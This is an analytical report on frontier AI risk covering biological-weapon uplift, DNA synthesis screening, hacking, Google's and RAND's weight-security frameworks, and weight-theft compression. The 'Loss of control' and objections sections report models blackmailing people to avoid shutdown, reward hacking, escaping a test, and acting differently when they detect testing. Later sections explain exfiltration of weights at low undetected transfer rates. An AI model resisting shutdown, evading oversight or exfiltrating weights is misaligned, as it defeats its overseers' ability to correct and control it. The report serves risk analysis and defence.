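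Newer models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, hid what the scientists did next, and asked models to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. The test is small, each model attempted each task once, and the criteria reward agreement with the laboratory's decision, which may not have been the only sensible choice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that many older tests use tidy images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

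The need for laboratory skill was still a barrier in mid-2025. That barrier is probably lower now, but the 2026 results come from computer-based tests, so we can't tell from them how much lower.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Whenever Anthropic finishes a model, it has to decide from this mixed evidence whether the model reaches either of two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a stronger group, such as a team with expert members and moderate resources, use novel weapons to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

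The people in Active Site's trial resemble the people CB-1 describes, but the two findings need not conflict. Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and the threshold also covers planning and the other stages, which the trial left out. The findings also serve different purposes. A scientist needs good evidence before claiming an effect, while a company deciding on safeguards has reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. Waiting could lead to a great many deaths if the risk is real, while acting early would lead to some unnecessary refusals if it is not.

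The company wrote the standard and assessed its own model against it, as OpenAI did with its "Critical" grade for hacking. Reaching CB-1 is a reason for stronger protections, including classifiers for biology, but it doesn't establish that a graduate with Opus 5.5 could make a weapon.

### Biological design tools and the agents that run them

CB-2 is about weapons that do not yet exist, and here the concern extends to a second family of AI systems called biological design tools. These models are trained on genetic sequences, protein structures and similar data instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of changing a gene or protein, or to propose new genes and proteins. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an August 2026 study in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16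 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the work could lead to new treatments.

Such tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one for the job, format the data, write small programs to connect one tool to the next, and interpret technical results. An AI agent, a model that can plan a task and operate other software by itself, can take over much of this work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, distinguishes two dangers. Agents could let untrained people use abilities that already exist, which requires no advance in biology. They could also help experts do things that nobody can do today, by searching far more designs and combining several tools. The Forum cites recent tests showing that agents can already choose and operate some of these tools at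 a basic level.

The design tools have their own safeguards, such as restricted access or the removal of hazardous data before training. The Forum considers these insufficient because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable protections inside a tool. The agent may also be able to rebuild some of a restricted tool's functions from published papers and open software. Securing frontier model weights is only a partial solution. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively small model, trained further on detailed biological data, can produce new designs. A group that wanted such a tool might not need to steal anything from a frontier company, although it would still benefit from a capable agent to run the tool.

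Automation could also reduce the need for skilled hands. Cloud laboratories use robots to run experiments for remote customers. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's center on AI and security, reports that models can now work with these laboratories to design and make "a variety of potentially concerning products" with no human involved at any stage. He adds that models are getting closer to making pathogens on their own. In a more ordinary project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, but it still needed staff to keep the laboratory running.

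The operator of a cloud laboratory can also refuse an order. Today's oversight relies on a trained scientist looking at an experiment and noticing if something is wrong. Teran warns that the builders of automated laboratories will need to add safeguards deliberately. Operators could start checking customers within a year, because banks and DNA suppliers already know how to do this. It is still a research problem to judge automatically whether a long series of harmless-looking experiments adds up to something dangerous.

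### How synthesis screening works

RAND's strategy against a pandemic-scale attack has four lines of defense. The first is limiting access to information, which includes the safeguards on models. The second is keeping materials from attackers, which includes synthesis screening. The third is detecting misuse early. The fourth is responding fast enough, and with a good enough chance of identifying the culprit, to discourage an attempt.

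Laboratories rarely build long stretches of DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Screening begins when the order arrives. Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

If either check raises a question, an employee follows up. Suppose a vaccine researcher at a university orders part of a gene from a dangerous pathogen. The software flags the order, the company confirms with the university that the project exists and the laboratory is suitable, and the order goes ahead. If the same order comes from a newly registered firm that won't explain its work, the company can refuse it and alert the authorities. Finally, the company keeps a record of the order, which lets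 investigators trace the purchase if something goes wrong and may deter attackers.

Benchtop synthesizers complicate this arrangement because they print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequence. The machine has to check the sequence or get approval from an outside screening service before each job.

### Where it leaks

The largest gap is that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so an American rule leaves many suppliers untouched. It also argues that a system that stops 99.9% of bad orders can still fail catastrophically if one capable attacker finds the remaining gap. That is true, but no protection in this field could close every gap.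 Incomplete screening still hinders attackers, because searching for a careless supplier takes time, carries risks and may lead them to a careful one by mistake.

Screening software can also fail. In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the programs that suppliers used. The researchers tested this only on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared, but the software will need further fixes when the design tools improve.

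Another weakness is that software that checks each item separately can miss what the whole order amounts to. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built a tool that assesses the entire order. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a Vietnamese news report, says the tool caught every disguised order in the researchers' test set without a false alarm. Real orders are likely to be messier than a test set. The tool also can't account for what a customer buys from other companies unless suppliers share information about customers they compete for.

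Screening covers only DNA that someone orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch (*Science*, quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). She supports screening but calls it only one measure among many.

### The law at the end of 2026

Screening started as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists first built a virus from chemicals, which showed that the technology could be misused. Companies had screening software within a few years. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened. A year later the Trump administration ordered agencies to revise or replace it.

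The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order above a minimum length with NIST-verified software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

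The earlier framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but NIST will now test them with trial orders. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

But the policy applies only to people who take federal research money. A private company or individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. The policy also doesn't cover benchtop machines that laboratories already own, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. A future president could withdraw the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

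Only legislation can extend gene synthesis screening to everyone, and two bipartisan bills would widen its coverage. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require all providers that sell to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that a House bill on the same subject went to committee at the end of August. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already aiming for enactment early in that Congress. The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write the rules, so they would probably not apply to private buyers' suppliers before 2028,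 even if Congress voted quickly.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening duties on suppliers throughout the EU. It binds nobody unless the European Parliament and the member states approve it. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. This works best for large companies that sell everywhere, since a small supplier with only local customers has no such incentive.

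### What a year is enough for

The American policy narrowly passes the one-year test. It takes full effect in October 2027, about 340 days after publication, and relies on software that large suppliers already run. NIST is the most likely cause of delay because it has to write the standards, verify the screening software and begin testing suppliers in that time, and Endy doubts that the funding is certain. A responsible supplier can already screen all its customers, including those the policy doesn't cover.

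Closing the rest of the gap will take longer. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the Active Site trial. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy about the results that an attacker can't tell which suppliers would let an order through. This secrecy conflicts somewhat with public accountability, and regulators will have to decide how much to publish. Old benchtop machines will stay in use for years unless someone pays to replace them.

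Controls on hazardous biological data are at an earlier stage. These data are detailed measurements that would help a design tool predict what makes a pathogen more dangerous. According to Teran, a shortage of data is holding back more powerful biological models, which makes new data a good place to apply controls. A laboratory or database could put its hazardous data behind an identity check within a year, using the same technology that protects medical records. Agreeing on which data are hazardous would take longer because journals, funders and governments have different interests, and scientists will reasonably object if the definition is too broad. Nobody can withdraw data that are already public, but developers can leave hazardous data out of a model's training set. However, Frontier Model Forum warns that further training may restore part of what the model lacks.

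Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 would also protect biological data, by having CISA guard genetic databases against attackers, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The bills wouldn't set rules on which data are too dangerous to share.

The remaining defenses are for when prevention has failed. They also work against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack ever comes. Health agencies already look for known pathogens in hospital samples and sewage, and they could extend this to more cities within a year by buying more of the same tests. Recognizing a new pathogen is harder. Homeland Security Newswire mentions a startup, Radical Numerics, that claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.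 Even if the claim is true, a national system would need laboratories, trained staff and an agreed way of deciding when an unusual result is an emergency.

Protective equipment is the simplest case. Good respirators exist and work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, and governments can stockpile them within a year if they order early. Supplying a whole workforce during a pandemic is harder, because every country would be ordering at once and factories take time to build. Better ventilation and air cleaning in public buildings would also help against unknown pathogens, but refitting a country's schools and hospitals takes many years.

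Vaccines take the longest to prepare. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but those vaccines drew on many years of earlier research, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. In a year, governments can fund research, reserve factory capacity and agree in advance on how to run emergency trials. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab partly to speed up work on vaccines and medicines, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI may well shorten the search for a vaccine candidate, but it will do less to shorten the trials, because researchers still have to wait to see whether people fall ill.

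## Why these two dangers are put first

Plans for testing frontier models usually start with hacking and biological weapons, though AI could also do harm by spreading false information, putting people out of work, concentrating power in a few companies or escaping its developers' control. For example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. It would test models for cybersecurity, biological threats and "agentic risks", such as attempts to get around safety guardrails, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*.

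The case for putting hacking and biology first has five premises:

1. The harm could be very large.
2. Models already have the dangerous ability, or soon will.
3. A malicious user needs little besides the model.
4. Defenses outside the AI companies respond more slowly than models improve.
5. Useful protections are known but unfinished.

A grave danger can still fail one of these tests. If only a government could cause it, diplomacy may matter more than checks on customers. If nobody knows how to reduce it, research has to come before deadlines.

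### How bad it could get

A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker stops acting, so a small group could in principle kill millions of people. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls biology "by far" the area that worries him most, because it could be so destructive and is so hard to defend against. Such an attack has no close precedent. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but Amodei points out that neither the cult nor the other notorious attackers he discusses used contagious agents, which were beyond their abilities.

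Hacking is more likely to cause financial losses than deaths. In June, Amodei warned that hacking could disrupt financial systems and critical infrastructure, according to Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow*. An attack on hospitals or a power grid can kill people, but engineers can usually get the systems running again.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave the category that combined weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A wave of ransomware could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, so the estimate is weak evidence of how severe either danger is by itself.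 Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

### How near the ability is

Sella Nevo told RAND in July 2026 that cyberattacks were "the most imminent risk, even if it's not the worst-case scenario". He thought models that let unskilled users break into an entire business network might spread within a year. AISI's December test suggests that the strongest models already have much of this ability, at least when no security team is watching. These models haven't spread yet, but criminals already have weaker tools. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes underground marketplaces selling ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.

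The evidence for biology is less direct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and that others are about to release similarly capable models with open weights. But being unable to rule out a risk is weaker evidence than finding one. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, calls it plausible that biology will see a jump like Mythos Preview's within six to twelve months, but gives no supporting measurements. Active Site's trial found no clear effect from mid-2025 models, and nobody has published a comparable trial with newer ones.

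### What a malicious user still needs

Hacking takes an internet connection and a modest amount of money. Nevo expects that once criminals everywhere have capable models, "all current bottlenecks for cybercrime and cyberattacks get removed". That goes a little too far, since a criminal still has to turn stolen data into cash and avoid arrest. But those problems haven't stopped today's criminals, who have to do far more of the work themselves.

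This premise is weakest for biology, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a place to work. Amodei argues for worrying anyway, because someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. Few of the people who do want to cause mass death are capable of it, but far more of them would be able to try if a model could lead anyone through the work.

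The argument holds even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, as long as there are enough attempts. Nobody knows how many there would be. Amodei's typical attacker is a "disturbed loner" who lacks discipline as well as skill, and a model can provide knowledge more easily than the patience for months of laboratory work. Automated laboratories could do some of that work if their operators accept the attacker's order.

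### How fast defenses respond

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Few organizations can install a patch that quickly. Nevo expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term because defenders will take time to catch up. Still, a software maker can send the same fix to millions of machines overnight, and AI can help write it.

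Vaccine trials and manufacturing take months, and the pathogen spreads in the meantime. In *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs call AI a critical tool for responding to outbreaks, but AI can't remove those delays. Hacking ability may be improving faster, but biological defenses have much further to go before they could respond in time.

### Whether useful protections exist

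Both dangers meet the fifth premise. Software makers know how to patch flaws, DNA suppliers know how to screen orders, and AI companies know many ways to guard weights and block dangerous requests. The remaining work is to apply these measures everywhere and make them harder to get around.

Anthropic's experience shows that a company can finish some of this work quickly. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding ways past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, but it built an automated system and met the goal on October 6, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal covered finding weaknesses, not fixing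 them.

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, down from 21%. This drop was one of the largest among the 24 risks. The experts may have considered these risks easier to reduce, or the drop may be large only because the original estimate was high.

The case for putting hacking first is that the danger is nearer and an attacker needs less besides AI, while the case for biology is that an attack could do more harm and defenses take longer to put in place. Nevo named cyberattacks when asked about the next year, and Amodei named biology when writing about how much destruction AI could make possible, so they don't contradict each other. The evidence so far doesn't settle how to divide a budget between a likely harm that people can mostly repair and a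 less likely one that they can't, so that remains a matter of judgment.

### Loss of control

Others worry more about loss of control, in which developers can't stop a model from pursuing goals they never intended. This can happen without a malicious user. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude was told it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible for the shutdown. Other developers' models often did the same.

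Critics call such experiments artificial because researchers set up situations that invite bad behavior. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognize only afterwards. He cites an experiment in real training environments where Claude was told not to cheat but could. After cheating, it adopted other destructive behaviors. OpenAI's models have since attacked Hugging Face after escaping an internal test, so such behavior is not limited to staged experiments.

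With pragmatic precautions, the experts surveyed gave weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. They gave an 11% chance to power centralization, in which a few companies or governments use AI to gain control over everyone else. Loss of control to misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, got 9%. These gaps are too small to support a firm ranking. Securing weights does nothing to prevent power centralization, and could make it slightly worse by keeping the strongest models in a few hands.

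### Why Google guards automated research most strictly

Google puts a different ability at the top when it decides how well to protect a model's weights. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous ability. The levels follow RAND's scale, on which level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers. Google added level 2+, which strengthens RAND's level 2 against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

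| What the model can do | Security level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help groups with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defenses are hard to build, but the groups that would gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defense and social adaptation could limit the damage |
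| Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the speed-up depends on more than the weights |
| Replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond the other thresholds |

This is version 3.1, from April 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google has recommended especially strong security for AI research abilities since at least February 2025. The gap between that recommendation and those for weapons and hacking has narrowed a little since then. Earlier editions recommended only level 2 for the weapons and hacking thresholds, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organization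 GovAI.

Google's main reason for the order is that automated AI research could lead to all the other dangerous abilities. Someone who stole an automated AI researcher, and had the chips to run it, could use it to build models that were better at biology, hacking and much else. Google thinks this could be catastrophic without an effective defense against such rapidly improving systems. It therefore accepts that level 4 may slow its own work considerably, though it considers such a slowdown unjustified for hacking.

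The reasoning about biological weapons overlooks the possibility that people who want a weapon could get the model without being able to steal it themselves. A state's hackers could steal the weights and then lose control of them, or a more skilled criminal group could steal and sell them. Google's confidence in automated cyber defense is also hard to reconcile with the thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview has found and nobody has yet fixed.

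The levels also cover only theft, not misuse by paying customers, so they do not rank the dangers as a whole. Google says that its recommendations will do little good unless the whole industry follows them, and that it may lower a level if comparable public models have weaker security.

Automated research also seems further off than the other two dangers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its newest frontier model, finds no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although some parts are becoming automated. Zvi's commentary on the report, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching its thresholds for hacking and biology. So a company can reasonably work on hacking and biology first while it prepares stricter security for a model that can do its researchers' jobs.

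### Objections to the argument

The most common objection is that the evidence for biological uplift is too weak to rank it near the top. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues themselves see substantial uncertainty about how much models add to the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making a weapon.

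The usual reply is that a small chance of an enormous harm deserves attention. If AI raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in a thousand, that would mean 10,000 additional expected deaths a year, enough to justify a great deal of spending. But the one in a thousand is invented for this example, and with one in a million the expected toll would be ten. Since nobody can measure the true number, the reply works best for protections that cost little or would be worth having anyway, such as synthesis screening and better outbreak detection. It works less well for measures that would keep thousands of biologists from using AI in ordinary research.

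Another objection is that hacking tools also help defenders. Bengio and colleagues warn that restricting harmful uses can slow defensive work, such as developing AI agents that find flaws before attackers do. Refusals and classifiers have this problem, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. Securing weights mostly avoids it, because vetted defenders can still use the model. The benefits to defenders are a good reason to choose protections carefully, but they don't make hacking less urgent.

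The third objection is that concentrating on misuse leads companies to neglect what models do on their own. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that they tend to cover predefined categories, such as weapons and hacking. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies typically described research directions instead.

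These two dangers come first partly because some protections against them also help against a rogue model. Google notes that securing weights also guards against a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere, and faster patching would leave a rogue model fewer software flaws to exploit. But checks on customers can't stop a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it, and testing may not reveal the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected during some of Anthropic's tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it treated the test as real use, it behaved worse.

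Google now tracks this danger separately, with a threshold for models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, to undermine human control. It couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching that threshold either. The GovAI reviewer thinks this is arguably the most important new threshold to get right, but finds its definition vague and sees no explanation of which tests would show that a model had reached it.

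Loss of control may therefore be just as severe as the other two dangers and nearly as close. It falls short mainly on the fifth premise, because developers have fewer finished protections against it. The five premises make a good case for spending the next year on hacking and biology, where known measures could reduce the danger soon. They don't show that loss of control matters less, and research on it has to continue if it is to produce protections companies can use.

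## How model weights could be stolen

Google's recommended security levels follow RAND's scale, which is based on attackers' capabilities. A hobbyist and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defenses, so RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
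|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
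| OC5 | The strongest states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The strongest states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Attackers in both classes have powers that no criminal has, such as legal cover and access to communications networks. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled researcher has no team and little money, but already has access to sensitive systems.

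These budgets date from 2024, when an attacker without skills had to hire people who had them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to take over AISI's hardened test network, which is well within an amateur's budget. That network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't mean every amateur can now match a syndicate, but headcount and money are becoming a poorer guide to what an attacker can do.

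### The 38 methods

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organizations. The cases below come from RAND's appendix, and the attackers in them were not targeting model weights.

| Category | Methods | A past case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Spies infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, using four zero-days |
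| Using existing passwords and keys | 4 | Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and internal messages |
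| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Attackers exploited flaws in Ray, software that many leading AI companies use, to reach sensitive data and steal computing power |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | The CIA picked up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine with microphones in an office below the embassy |
| Physical access | 7 | Robbers broke into a Chicago data center, incapacitated the guard and took servers, the fourth break-in there in two years |
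| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Thieves reached the financial data of 110 million customers of the retailer Target by way of its heating and air-conditioning supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade |

RAND's experts gave each method a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. They first proposed scores, then commented on drafts and argued about them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a rough center of opinion, not a calculated average.

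Each score is the chance that one operation gets an attacker one step closer to the weights, not the chance that the weights are stolen. The scores are for an average technology company with ordinary security. The odds at each step should be lower against a well-defended AI company, and a thief usually needs several steps. But attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

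RAND counts a method as feasible for a class of attacker if it scores above 1. By that standard, 10 of the 38 methods are feasible for amateurs, 15 for professional individuals, and 29 for syndicates and insiders. A standard state operation could use 37, all except a military takeover of the building, and a top-priority one could use all 38. The strongest states get the highest score on 20 methods, compared with two for syndicates and insiders.

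Tricking employees into helping, known as social engineering, scores 3 even for amateurs. Finding a less secure extra copy of the weights scores 3 for syndicates and 5 for states. Nine methods are feasible only for states, although RAND's text counts eight. They include an armed break-in and getting a trained agent hired by the company. An AI company can reasonably put off defending against these nine methods only if it is worried about criminals and not states.

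### Why one strong defense doesn't make up for a weak one

Many of the methods are separate routes to the same weights, and the attacker chooses which to take. Suppose there are three independent routes, two with a 10% chance of success and one with a 50% chance. An attacker who tries all three has about a 60% chance of reaching the weights. If the company spends its whole budget on closing the two harder routes, that chance falls only to 50%.

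RAND warns that better protection against unauthorized code doesn't compensate for weak physical security or a bribed employee. A company can patch every program within hours and still have its weights stolen because a researcher forgot to delete a temporary copy. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but an intruder who reaches the machine can install something that captures the key when an authorized user next logs in.

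Attackers also combine categories. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. The attackers used the flaw to record the employee's password, which they then used to get into sensitive company material. Even excellent security in LastPass's own offices might not have prevented this breach.

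Theft that works through people is the hardest kind to prevent with technology. A recruiter from an intelligence service can hide who they work for and appeal to a cause the employee supports. RAND gives the example of someone who believes that AI progress should be slower and might agree to a plan presented as a way to slow it down. The employee may not know that they are working for a foreign government.

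### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and spies, and about what states can do. Fewer people have experience with these methods, and those who know most about state operations often can't discuss them.

One of the experts' sharpest disputes was over how many zero-days a state can use at once. Software monitoring and a few layers of defense may stop an attacker who has two, but an attacker with fifty can disable the monitoring as well. RAND notes that a Chinese law requires people to disclose zero-days to the state before they tell the software's maker, which would give the government a steady supply. The experts also disagreed about side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from a machine's sound, electricity use or radio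 emissions. Many thought such leaks carry far too little data to copy the weights, but the leaks could reveal a key that unlocks them.

Most experts agreed that nobody knows how feasible AI-specific attacks are. Opinions on model extraction, which works out the weights from the model's answers, ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers have extracted one part of several OpenAI models this way, but that part is far from a whole model. RAND marked all five AI-specific methods, including distillation, as likely to change quickly.

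The scores for states may be too low, because experts can't score a method they have never heard of and the usual cost estimates overstate what a state pays for an attack. For example, a new way into a popular browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it on the next target for very little. The experts did agree that insiders are a significant risk that deserves a lot of work.

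### Why the size of the file helps the defender

A password fits on a slip of paper. Research ideas are nearly as portable, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A thief who reaches a frontier model's weights still has to get terabytes of data out unnoticed. The time this takes is:

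time = size / (compression factor × undetected transfer rate)

The undetected transfer rate is how fast the thief can send data without setting off an alarm. It can be far below the speed of the connection, because a sudden increase in outgoing data is easy to spot. A thief who can hide 1 megabit a second in the normal traffic would need about 185 days to send a 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits). If the thief can compress the file to a tenth of its size, the transfer takes about 18.5 days.

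Those months matter because each day gives the company another chance to notice the transfer. If its monitoring has a 1% chance of catching the transfer on any given day, the thief has about a 16% chance of finishing the 185-day transfer undetected and about an 83% chance of finishing the 18.5-day one.

The transfer rate matters as much as compression. At 100 megabits a second, the uncompressed file can be transferred in less than two days, so a cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, is an attractive control. But the file's size offers no protection when the data doesn't go through a monitored connection. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so an insider who can plug one into the right machine doesn't need months to take the file. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 19 times as much data as in this example.

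### How far a thief could compress the weights

Developers already compress models, typically by a factor of two to four, to make them cheaper to run. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to keep working well. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) points out, however, that a thief can compress the weights so much that the model is damaged, send out the small file, and then repair the model with some extra training.

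In a test on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, the method cut storage from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 by replacing groups of weights with the closest match from a short shared list. After further training to repair the compressed model, it scored 54.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 for the original. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, about what guessing would give, so the compressed file did preserve the model's knowledge. The repair training used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

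Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Their headline range of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs" far exceeds what they measured on working models. With Qwen2-7B, a larger model, the score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 at about sevenfold compression and to 48.5 at about 11-fold. That model got a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the loss. The most extreme figure, 160-fold for Llama-3-70B, comes from comparing the compressed weights with the originals, not from repairing the model and testing whether it could still answer questions.

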